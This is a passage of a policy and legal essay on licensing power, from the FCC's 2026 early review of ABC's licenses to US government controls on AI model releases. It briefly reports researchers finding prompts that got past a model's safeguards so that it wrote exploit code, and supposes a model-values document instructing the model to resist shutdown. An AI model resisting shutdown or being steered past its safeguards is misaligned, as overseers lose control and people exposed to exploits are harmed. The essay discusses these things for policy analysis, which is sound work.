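Several filings on the ABC licenses make this argument, the most detailed from TechFreedom, a technology policy group. Szóka and Cohn (2026), in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny*, note that President Trump had demanded revocation for years and that the FCC had the power to attempt it. They argue that the FCC ordered early renewal instead because revocation would have forced it to prove its case. The three-paragraph order that the FCC (2026) issued on April 28 mentioned "possible violations", including unlawful discrimination, but did not identify a particular act by any of the eight stations.

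The legal question matters most if the FCC refuses a renewal years before the license is due to expire. ABC's New York license runs until June 2031. If the FCC had refused to renew it in 2027, the station would have either lost its channel once its appeals ran out or kept it until 2031. In its May 29 notice, the FCC (2026) wrote that after a denial it would offer the channel to others, and that the licenses would stay in effect "pending the outcome of the proceeding". Szóka and Cohn read this as a claim that a license could end as soon as the proceeding did, which they think amounts to revocation. They argue that Congress wrote a specific procedure for ending a license early, and that the FCC cannot avoid it by using a more general power.

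FCC precedents suggest that an early renewal order has little effect on when a station could lose its license. In 1958 WAUB, a station in Auburn, New York, complained that such an order amounted to a conditional revocation. The FCC assured the station that its license would run to its normal end in 1960 whatever happened at the hearing. In the LeFlore Broadcasting case of 1972, the agency ordered an application seven months before the license expired, only three months earlier than the rules would require today. It ordered a hearing in 1974, and the appeals court did not rule until 1980, so the early order made little difference to the length of the case.

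In LeFlore, the FCC considered revocation but decided against it because the license was in its last year and the case could not finish before a renewal application was due. That reason did not apply to ABC, whose licenses do not begin to expire until 2028. WABC-TV's *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* adds that the FCC changed the expiration dates of all eight licenses in its public database to May 28, 2026. FCC staff told the station that this was only a technical step needed for the system to accept an early application.

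Szóka and Cohn are less convincing when they argue that the grounds for revoking a license are much narrower than those for refusing to renew one, because the loosest ground for revocation brings back the public interest standard. The burden of proof is the more important difference between revocation and nonrenewal.

Government lawyers answered in the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the stations would lose no rights. They said the stations would stay on the air throughout and could take full part in the hearing, and that a hearing order would have to specify the issues "with particularity". They also pointed out that the eight-year term is not fixed, because Congress lets the FCC renew for a shorter period. Szóka and Cohn reply that this power applies to the next term, not to one already running.

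This answers the complaint that ABC would get no hearing, but not the complaint about the burden of proof. The lawyers even wrote that an injunction would only free ABC and Disney "from the burdens of proving their case", which the FCC would have carried in a revocation. They also said the FCC would grant the applications if the stations met the test. But ABC (2026) called the prospect of an early hearing "a charade", since the FCC could rule against the stations years before it could lawfully renew their licenses.

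ABC won its injunction on the ground of retaliation, so the courts have not yet decided whether early renewal can shorten a license. The administration has not tested the safeguards on revocation either, because it has not tried to revoke any of ABC's licenses. Its choice of early renewal instead suggests that it expected those safeguards to be an obstacle, and early renewal put ABC under pressure for months without triggering them.

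### Private contacts with commissioners

A fair hearing is worth little if the commissioners have already made up their minds in private talks with one side. The House inquiry that exposed the bribery over Miami's Channel 10 also found private contacts in a dispute over Channel 2, which the FCC moved from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. Harry Tenenbaum, whose company ran a weaker St. Louis station and wanted the channel, lobbied commissioners in their offices, took them to lunch and sent them turkeys at Christmas. Sangamon Valley Television, which wanted the channel for Springfield, did not know about the lobbying and so could not respond to it.

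The government argued that the FCC had been making a general rule about where channels should go, so the limits on private contacts in contested hearings did not apply. In *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and held that basic fairness required an open process whenever an agency was deciding between "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege", whatever the agency called the proceeding. The FCC had to start again, but it still kept Channel 2 in St. Louis, with the station that Tenenbaum's company had run.

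The FCC adopted written rules on private (ex parte) contacts in hearing cases in 1965, and in 1976 Congress banned such contacts in formal hearings across the federal government. Officials must put any that occur on the public record, and a party that breaks the ban can lose its case.

*Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) concerned FCC limits on the films and sports that pay-cable channels could show, which were meant to protect broadcasters. When the D.C. Circuit asked for a list of private contacts during the rulemaking, the FCC submitted more than sixty pages. The judges wrote that officials should refuse private discussions once they have formally proposed a rule, and should publish a summary of any that take place. Within months, another panel of the same court confined the strict ban on private contacts to disputes like Sangamon Valley's, in which rivals compete for something valuable.

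The FCC now sorts its cases by how much private contact it allows. Contested license applications normally start as "restricted", which forbids private contact. For the ABC renewals, the May 29 notice changed this to "permit-but-disclose", so either side could meet officials privately if it filed a summary within two business days. The FCC said its staff needed to be free to discuss the case and obtain information. It often makes the same change for large mergers, including Skydance's purchase of Paramount. Skydance's letter making promises about CBS is in the public docket, so outsiders could see what it had offered, but disclosure did not stop the FCC from accepting.

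None of these rules applies to what a president says in public. In August 2025 Trump wrote online that ABC and NBC should lose their licenses. That November he told an ABC reporter that the network should lose its license and that "we have a great [FCC] Chairman who should look at that." He called for revocation again during his televised address in July 2026. The rules on private contacts are meant to stop secret arguments that the other side cannot answer, and ABC had the same access to these remarks as Carr did. The government's lawyers defended the remarks as an ordinary use of the presidency's "bully pulpit".

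In a 1993 case about logging and the spotted owl, a federal appeals court on the West Coast held that the ban on private contacts in formal hearings covers the president and White House staff. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* may weaken that ruling, because a president who supervises all of an agency's work can claim to be its superior rather than an outsider. The statutory ban also applies only once a formal hearing is in prospect, and the FCC had not ordered one for ABC.

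Courts have a separate remedy for officials who prejudge a case in public. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit threw out an FTC order against a finishing school because the FTC's chairman had given a speech that seemed to condemn the school while its appeal was pending. Carr has said he remains "open-minded" about ABC, and the government's lawyers cited a 2007 ruling that officials may speak vigorously without being biased. Even if Carr had to withdraw, the case would go to commissioners whom the same president could dismiss.

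### When ordering a hearing is enough

Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit observed in 1975 that losing a license was the main threat to a broadcaster, but that "sub rosa bureaucratic hassling", by which he meant inquiries, record-keeping and lawyers' bills, was more pervasive. By August 2026 ABC and Disney had answered more than 600 requests from the FCC and handed over more than 12,900 pages. They feared that a hearing would be worse. As Tayloe (2026) reported in *Disney Asks Federal Court to Block FCC Early Renewal Proceeding*, Disney told the court that the FCC could order a hearing at "any moment", and the judge required the agency to notify her if it did.

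A hearing order often ends a merger because the buyer's financing expires or the contract lets either company withdraw after a certain date.

| | Sinclair and Tribune | Standard General and Tegna |
|---|---|---|
| Price, not counting debt | $3.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Announced | May 8, 2017 | February 22, 2022 |
| Hearing ordered | July 19, 2018 | February 24, 2023 |
| Who ordered it | All four commissioners | FCC staff, without a vote |
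| Abandoned | August 9, 2018 | May 22, 2023 |
| Days from order to collapse | 21 | 87 |

Sinclair, a conservative station owner, had promised to sell some stations to comply with ownership limits. The commissioners suspected that it would still control three of them, in Chicago, Dallas and Houston, and had not been honest about this. The Chicago buyer was a business associate of Sinclair's chairman and was to pay only $60 million. The FCC had a Republican majority, and Carr, then a commissioner, voted for the hearing. Five days later Trump complained that the FCC's treatment of a "Conservative voice" was unfair. The chairman, Ajit Pai, later told senators that the White House counsel had phoned to ask about the case but had expressed no view. The FCC did not reverse itself, which is good evidence that it acted independently on that occasion. But no judge ever decided whether Sinclair had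 misled the agency. The company paid $48 million in 2020 to settle that and other investigations.

The Standard General case arose under a Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel. Her staff reasonably asked whether the deal would raise cable bills and eliminate newsroom jobs, but they did not refer those questions to a judge until a year after the companies had announced the deal. By then, the buyer's financing was due to expire in three months. Unions and leading Democrats in Congress had criticized the deal, and the commission's two Republicans, including Carr, objected to the referral order. In April 2023 the D.C. Circuit turned away the companies' challenge to it. Nobody has shown that the staff meant to block the deal, but staff who did mean to block it could have issued the same order.

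Delay can also protect an owner, as it did RKO General. A rival company, Fidelity Television, applied for RKO's Los Angeles channel in 1965. The case grew to cover misconduct by RKO's parent, General Tire, including illegal political contributions and payments abroad. In 1980 the FCC voted four to three to take away RKO's television licenses in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The next year the D.C. Circuit upheld only the loss of the Boston license, because RKO had hidden a federal investigation of its parent from the FCC. In 1987 an administrative law judge found RKO unfit to hold its fourteen remaining licenses. The FCC then let RKO sell stations instead of finishing the case. Disney bought the Los Angeles station in 1988 for $324 million, about a third of which went to Fidelity.

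RKO paid lawyers for more than two decades, but it kept the Los Angeles station for twenty-three years after the challenge began, and then kept most of the sale price. A long case favors a company that already has what it wants and is much harder on one that needs permission. ABC was in between, since its stations could keep broadcasting but an FCC policy generally prevents owners from selling a station while a hearing on their fitness is pending. *Opposition to Petitions to Deny* (Turner and Wood, 2026), a filing by the advocacy group Free Press, points out that ABC would have suffered whatever the FCC did next, because a hearing could take years and the threat would remain if the FCC did nothing.

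### Approval by default for AI models

A developer with a finished but unreleased model would be in Tribune's position, not RKO's, so a slow hearing would hurt it even if the procedure were fair.

One solution is to set a deadline after which approval is automatic. The developer could release the model after, say, sixty days unless the licensing body had refused permission and given its reasons. Federal law already takes this approach to mergers and drug trials. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait thirty days, and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A drug company may begin testing a new drug on people thirty days after it files its plans, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders it to wait. The FCC has an informal 180-day target for reviewing mergers, but nothing happens if it takes longer, and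 it paused the count more than once while reviewing Sinclair's deal.

The safety objection is that an agency can miss a deadline for innocent reasons, such as having too few experts, and a dangerous model would then go on sale before anyone had finished checking it. In an invented example, a licensing body reviews fifty models a year and fails to finish five of them on time. Each of those five has a one-in-fifty chance of being dangerous, and two more months of review would catch the danger. Each month of delay costs a developer $100 million.

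Under approval by default, a dangerous model would be released about once in ten years. Making developers wait would delay 4.9 safe models a year by two months each, at a total annual cost of $980 million. Approval by default is therefore cheaper only if a dangerous release would do less than $9.8 billion of harm. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would do far more. The hardest cases are also likely to take the longest, so the unfinished reviews probably include more than their share of dangerous models. If one in ten of those models were dangerous, the break-even point would fall to $1.8 billion.

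Deadlines can also make reviewers hurry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data.

Congress could limit the default to models that have passed published tests for specific dangerous abilities. If a model failed any of them, the developer would have to wait, but it would get a hearing within weeks, and the licensing body would have to prove the danger. The clock would start only once evaluators had working access to the model, since a developer could otherwise supply a broken copy and let the time run out. An official who wanted to stall could claim that the access did not work, so a judge would need the power to settle that dispute within days.

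The hearing would need its own deadline. If officials could meet the sixty-day limit by ordering a hearing with no end date, a developer would be no better off than Standard General was.

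## What the courts stopped, how long it took, and whether AI models get the same protection

Deadlines and burdens of proof help a developer only if a judge will enforce them. Broadcasters have had a right to appeal licensing decisions since 1927, but for decades the courts mostly sided with the regulators. When judges later began to stop abuses, their rulings usually came years after the damage. AI developers start with one legal advantage, because judges justified weaker free-speech rights for broadcasters mainly by the shortage of frequencies, which doesn't apply to software.

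### The years of deference

The federal appeals court in Washington could replace the Radio Commission's judgment with its own until Congress ended that power in 1930. Since then, judges have been able to overturn a licensing decision that breaks the law or lacks substantial evidence, but not one they merely disagree with.

Robert Shuler, the Los Angeles preacher who lost his station over his attacks on officials, appealed in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932). He had some reason to hope, because in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had lifted an order that shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for attacking local officials. The justices called that order a prior restraint and said that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel. But the appeals court saw no prior restraint in Shuler's case, reasoning that he could go on attacking officials but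 had no right to use a radio station to do it. Shuler had done much the same thing as the newspaper's editor, but he lost because he needed a license.

The Supreme Court was just as deferential in *NBC v. United States* (1943). When the networks called the FCC's rules on their contracts arbitrary, Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that a court was the wrong place to argue that the rules were unwise. He also rejected their First Amendment claim, because radio had no room for everyone who wanted to broadcast. The Court relied on the same argument in *Red Lion* (1969). The 1943 decision did set a limit on choosing applicants by their political views, but the Court never had to enforce it because nobody in the case had accused the FCC of doing that.

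### WLBT

The courts' best-known intervention concerned WLBT, the station in Jackson, Mississippi, that cut off an interview with Thurgood Marshall in 1955. Two years later it broadcast a pro-segregation program and refused to give the other side airtime. The FCC renewed its license anyway, calling its violations isolated. More complaints followed the violence over integration at the University of Mississippi in 1962.

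In 1964 the United Church of Christ and two local civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's license. They had monitored a typical week of programs and found that the station rarely showed black people and treated them disrespectfully. The FCC admitted that the charges were serious but held no hearing. It would not let the petitioners take part because, in its view, only someone facing financial loss or electrical interference could contest a license. In May 1965 it renewed the license for one year, on condition that WLBT stop discriminating. The chairman, E. William Henry, and one other commissioner had wanted a hearing.

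In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*, Burger (1966) overturned the renewal. Warren Burger, who became chief justice three years later, pointed out that the FCC's rule let a company object to a station's license if it competed with the station's owner in selling appliances, but did not let the station's viewers object. He held that the FCC must admit some responsible representatives of the audience. He also held that it must order a hearing, because it had renewed WLBT's license in the hope that the station would improve, without finding that renewal would serve the public interest.

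The FCC held the hearing and in 1968 gave WLBT a full three-year license. The examiner had put the burden of proof on the church and dismissed its week of monitoring as worthless. One viewer testified that she had phoned the station after it cut off a network report on a lunch-counter sit-in, and that a man there admitted why. The examiner struck his answer from the record as hearsay.

A year later, in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC*, Burger (1969) called the agency's conduct "beyond repair". The court saw no point in another hearing on the same application, so it canceled the license and told the FCC to invite new applicants. Two of the judges later wrote that the FCC was at least as much to blame as the station for the "scandalous delay". WLBT's owner could still reapply, and it ran the station until a nonprofit group took over in 1971.

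This safeguard worked in the WLBT case, where the court twice stopped the FCC from keeping the station's license in force. But the ruling that canceled the license came fourteen years after the first complaint, and a church had to do much of the work that the FCC should have done.

The 1966 ruling also helped people with other motives. Burger expected some "spurious petitions", though he thought the expense would discourage most of them. The man who sold Midwestern stations protection against petitions from black groups depended on the access the ruling had created, as did the conservative groups that petitioned against ABC in 2026. Federal courts have since become stricter about who may sue, as *Murthy* showed, so an audience group today might take part in an FCC case but be unable to appeal the result.

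### A new rule for old broadcasts

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court stopped the FCC from punishing broadcasters under a policy it had adopted after the broadcasts. For years the agency had generally tolerated a single stray expletive, but in 2004 it decided that one could be a violation. It applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox carried live in 2002 and 2003, and to a 2003 episode of ABC's *NYPD Blue* that briefly showed a woman's bare buttocks. The FCC fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million. It did not fine Fox, and argued that Fox therefore had no grounds to complain. The Court disagreed, because the FCC could count the violations against Fox in a later case.

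The justices threw out both FCC decisions without dissent because the networks had received no fair notice that a brief lapse could break the rules. They did not decide whether the policy was constitutional, and the FCC remained free to apply it to later programs. A fair-notice requirement would therefore help an AI developer that released a model under published tests and then faced a penalty under stricter ones. It would not stop a licensing body from adopting bad tests for the next model.

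### How long the courts took

The table gives the time from an official act to the ruling that first settled or suspended it.

| What officials did | Date | Ruling | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to renew Shuler's license | November 1931 | November 1932 | 1 year | Refusal upheld |
| Restricted network contracts | May 1941 | May 1943 | 2 years | Rules upheld |
| Gave Miami's Channel 10 to an airline subsidiary | February 1957 | July 1961 | 4 years 5 months | Subsidiary lost the channel |
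| Renewed WLBT's license for a year | May 1965 | June 1969 | 4 years 1 month | License canceled |
| Ruled for the Republican National Committee against CBS | 1970 | 1971 | About a year | FCC overturned |
| Pressed the networks into the family viewing policy | April 1975 | November 1976 | 1 year 7 months | Pressure found unlawful, then judgment thrown out in 1979 |
| Fined ABC over *NYPD Blue* | February 2008 | June 2012 | 4 years 4 months | Fine thrown out |
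| Pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association | April 2018 | May 2024 | 6 years 1 month | Lawsuit revived, then dismissed in 2025 |
| Barred agencies and military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | February 2026 | March 2026 | 27 days | Ban suspended, then ruled unlawful in August |
| Called in ABC's licenses early | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 months | Early review halted |

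These cases were chosen for their prominence, not at random, so the true average could be longer or shorter. The two quickest results were both preliminary injunctions, which a judge can grant before trial if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. ABC and Anthropic could meet that test quickly partly because officials had attacked them in public. Companies without such evidence usually have to wait for a final ruling.

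Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $100 million a month for eight months, until a better one replaced it. If an official unlawfully blocked the release, a court order after one month would save $700 million of the $800 million. An order after seven months would save $100 million, and an order after a year would save nothing. The developer probably couldn't recover the lost earnings, because the government is often immune from damages, as the writers who challenged the family viewing policy found.

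Courts can move much faster when they choose to. In June 1971 a judge stopped *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court lifted the ban fifteen days later. The justices gave the case priority because the government was trying to block publication.

### What the law demands when speech needs a license

Courts start from the presumption that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. Two cases explain what a licensing law needs in order to overcome it.

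Ronald Freedman showed a film in a Baltimore theater without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the way the board worked. It had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed with it had to start a lawsuit. In an earlier Maryland case, the first court ruling had taken four months. The justices required three safeguards:

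- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- A judge must then decide promptly.
- The censor must carry the burden of proof.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), a Cleveland newspaper wanted to put newsracks on the sidewalks of Lakewood, Ohio, where the mayor could refuse a permit or add any conditions he thought necessary and reasonable. The newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that it could do so, because a publisher that depends on an official's goodwill may censor itself without ever being refused a permit. Justice William Brennan noted that the mayor could satisfy the ordinance by writing that a permit was "not in the public interest". The public interest has also been the legal test for broadcast licenses for almost a century.

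An AI developer would therefore prefer to be in the newspaper's position rather than a broadcaster's. But *Lakewood* applies only to licenses closely connected with expression. Brennan distinguished newsrack permits from building permits, which a newspaper needs for its offices but which a city can rarely use for censorship. In later cases the Court relaxed the *Freedman* rules for permits that do not depend on what anyone plans to say. A license to release a model is like a building permit if officials test only whether the model can break into computers, but much more like a newsrack permit if they also examine what it tells people about politics.

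### Are weights and outputs speech?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that it generally does not. The other side relies on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but it withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. Rozenshtein reads the court's reasoning narrowly anyway, arguing that nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of weights, which mainly tell a computer what to do.

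Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that people can't read the pits on a CD either, yet courts still protect the music. He regards a language model as an edited collection of other people's writing. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts, so choosing the training data resembles the editorial judgment that courts protect in newspapers. Rozenshtein's argument works better against the claim that weights communicate by themselves, but Paradis is more convincing about the choice of data. Even so, a rule against releasing models that can design pathogens would regulate an ability, not the selection of texts.

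Most people use a model on its developer's computers and never handle its weights, so for them the dispute is about outputs. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that nobody with constitutional rights is speaking when a chatbot answers, because its developer could not have predicted the answer and might disagree with it. He cites a good deal of opposing scholarship. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, for example, think the outputs are often the developer's speech, while Cass Sunstein attributes them to the user. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also treats outputs as speech, and fears that otherwise the government could decide what answers AI may give.

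These positions are closer in practice than they sound. If a model is speech, a restriction generally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic is plainly such an interest, and Paradis accepts that some laws survive the test. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield treat models as tools for speech, which get weaker protection. A restriction on a tool must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and go no further than that interest requires. They would uphold a ban on releasing models that help make biological weapons, but they agree courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticize the government.

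The documents in which companies set out their models' values are a hard case. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating them. A licensing body might have a good safety reason to ask for changes to such a document, for example if it includes an instruction to resist being shut down. But the same power would let officials demand changes to its passages on politics.

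### Building in the safeguards anyway

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections anyway. This makes practical sense. If Congress left the protections out and the courts later decided that weights were speech, a judge could suspend the licensing law, and nobody would have to submit a dangerous model for review until Congress passed a new one. If Congress included them and weights turned out not to be speech, government lawyers and judges would have some extra work.

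In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favor restricting dangerous models and are fairly optimistic that courts would allow it. They doubt that model weights are speech, but expect courts to allow a requirement for approval before release even if weights are speech, because an approval process can include the necessary safeguards. They think a law that let the government classify AI research would be much harder to defend, since the government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They worry more about an agency writing its rules too slowly to keep up with AI than about losing in court.

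A licensing law could adapt the *Freedman* rules. For example, after refusing a model, the licensing body could have ten days to ask a judge to confirm the refusal, and the judge could have thirty days to rule. The model would stay off the market until the ruling, which would take at most forty days, compared with years in most rows of the table.

The strongest objection is that officials may have good reason to fear a model without being able to prove what it will do, and their ignorance is a reason for caution. Congress could deal with this by requiring them to prove, for example, that the model failed a published test or that the developer's evidence did not rule out a listed danger. They would not have to prove that a disaster would follow, so a judge could review their decision without predicting the future. This burden of proof is lighter than the one Maryland's censors had to meet,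 and a court that regarded weights as ordinary speech might reject it.

### Punishing a developer for its opinions

A developer can also claim the right not to be punished for its views, whether or not model weights count as speech. Similarly, a restaurant that loses its license over its owner's politics can object without proving that its food is speech.

Anthropic won on this ground in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for these limits in public. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to the Pentagon's terms. Amodei published a refusal on February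 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued, and ruled them unlawful on August 27. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin did not believe it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a high security clearance, and nobody had called it a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers also conceded that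 Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin protected Amodei's own speech, in his essay, interview and statements.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on a separate designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, it ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found sufficient grounds for seeing a national security risk. The court had refused Anthropic's April request for a temporary halt but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

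The two rulings concern different laws, and the measures that Lin struck down reached much further. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else. Refusing a release license also interferes with a developer's sales to others, so a developer refused out of spite should have at least as strong a claim as Anthropic had in California. But a licensing body for dangerous models could nearly always offer a national security reason, and the D.C. Circuit accepted one. If Congress sent appeals from an AI licensing body to that court, as it does for FCC licensing decisions, the September ruling would make developers' cases harder.

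Even a developer that proved retaliation might not get its license. Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. A judge who found that officials had refused a model in retaliation would probably tell them to decide again on proper grounds, and the model could still fail an honest safety test.

The developer would also have to prove the official's motive. If the official said nothing in public and kept asking for more safety tests, the developer would have to rely on the deadline in the licensing law.

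## How the US government controlled AI model releases in 2026

In 2026 no licensing law covered AI models, so developers had no statutory deadline to rely on and no formal refusal to appeal. The government still used an export-control law and informal requests to force two of the most capable models off the market and limit the launch of a third. It also wrote a framework for reviewing other models, which it will not publish.

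### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be delayed an executive order for weeks.

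President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had sixty days to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it early to "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose these partners together. The thirty-day limit applies only to the release to partners, so the public could wait longer.

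Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. This stops agencies from using that section as a source of licensing power, but it does not affect any power they have under other laws. A White House official later described the clause too broadly, as a bar on mandatory licensing. Another clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law.

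### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations, which could use it for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

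An official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort", as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no request to pause. In it, Anthropic complains that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

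The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. Anthropic now needed a license before any foreign national in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly ninety minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models off for everyone.

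Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but other researchers could check it. More than eighty cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

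A second letter on June 26 let a list of named organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the June 12 order, points out that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and provides no notice, hearing or appeal.

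### A legal theory that no court examined

Lutnick cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits the order poorly because the order also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some public basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would misuse the models, but no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

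Using a model remotely is also probably not an export, because the customer receives answers but never the model. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power in June. The department's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using.

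Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects that reply with an analogy to software. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable version from it. The analogy is good but does not settle the question, because distillation may recover far more of a model's ability than reverse engineering recovers of a program.

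Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The controls ended a week later, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion then dropped the case. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without having defended it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and an informal request

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, but OpenAI received no order to do so. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the talks attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

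OpenAI announced the limited preview on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company assessed that the model could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack without help. In the approval process, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

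After more testing by Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

The official was right about the law, but the administration's conduct is hard to reconcile with the statement. According to Axios's source, Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. After the June 12 recall and this testimony, companies have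 good reason to treat the government's requests as instructions.

The Center for American Progress reads OpenAI's cooperation as a response to what had happened to Anthropic. That is probably part of the reason, but Axios's source said OpenAI had already been working with the administration on the release before the recall.

### A secret framework and a public accord

The administration finished the framework on time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House on August 4 and agreed to it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details. A developer outside the group therefore can't find out whether its next model would be covered. That gives the participants an advantage over newcomers, whether or not anyone intended it.

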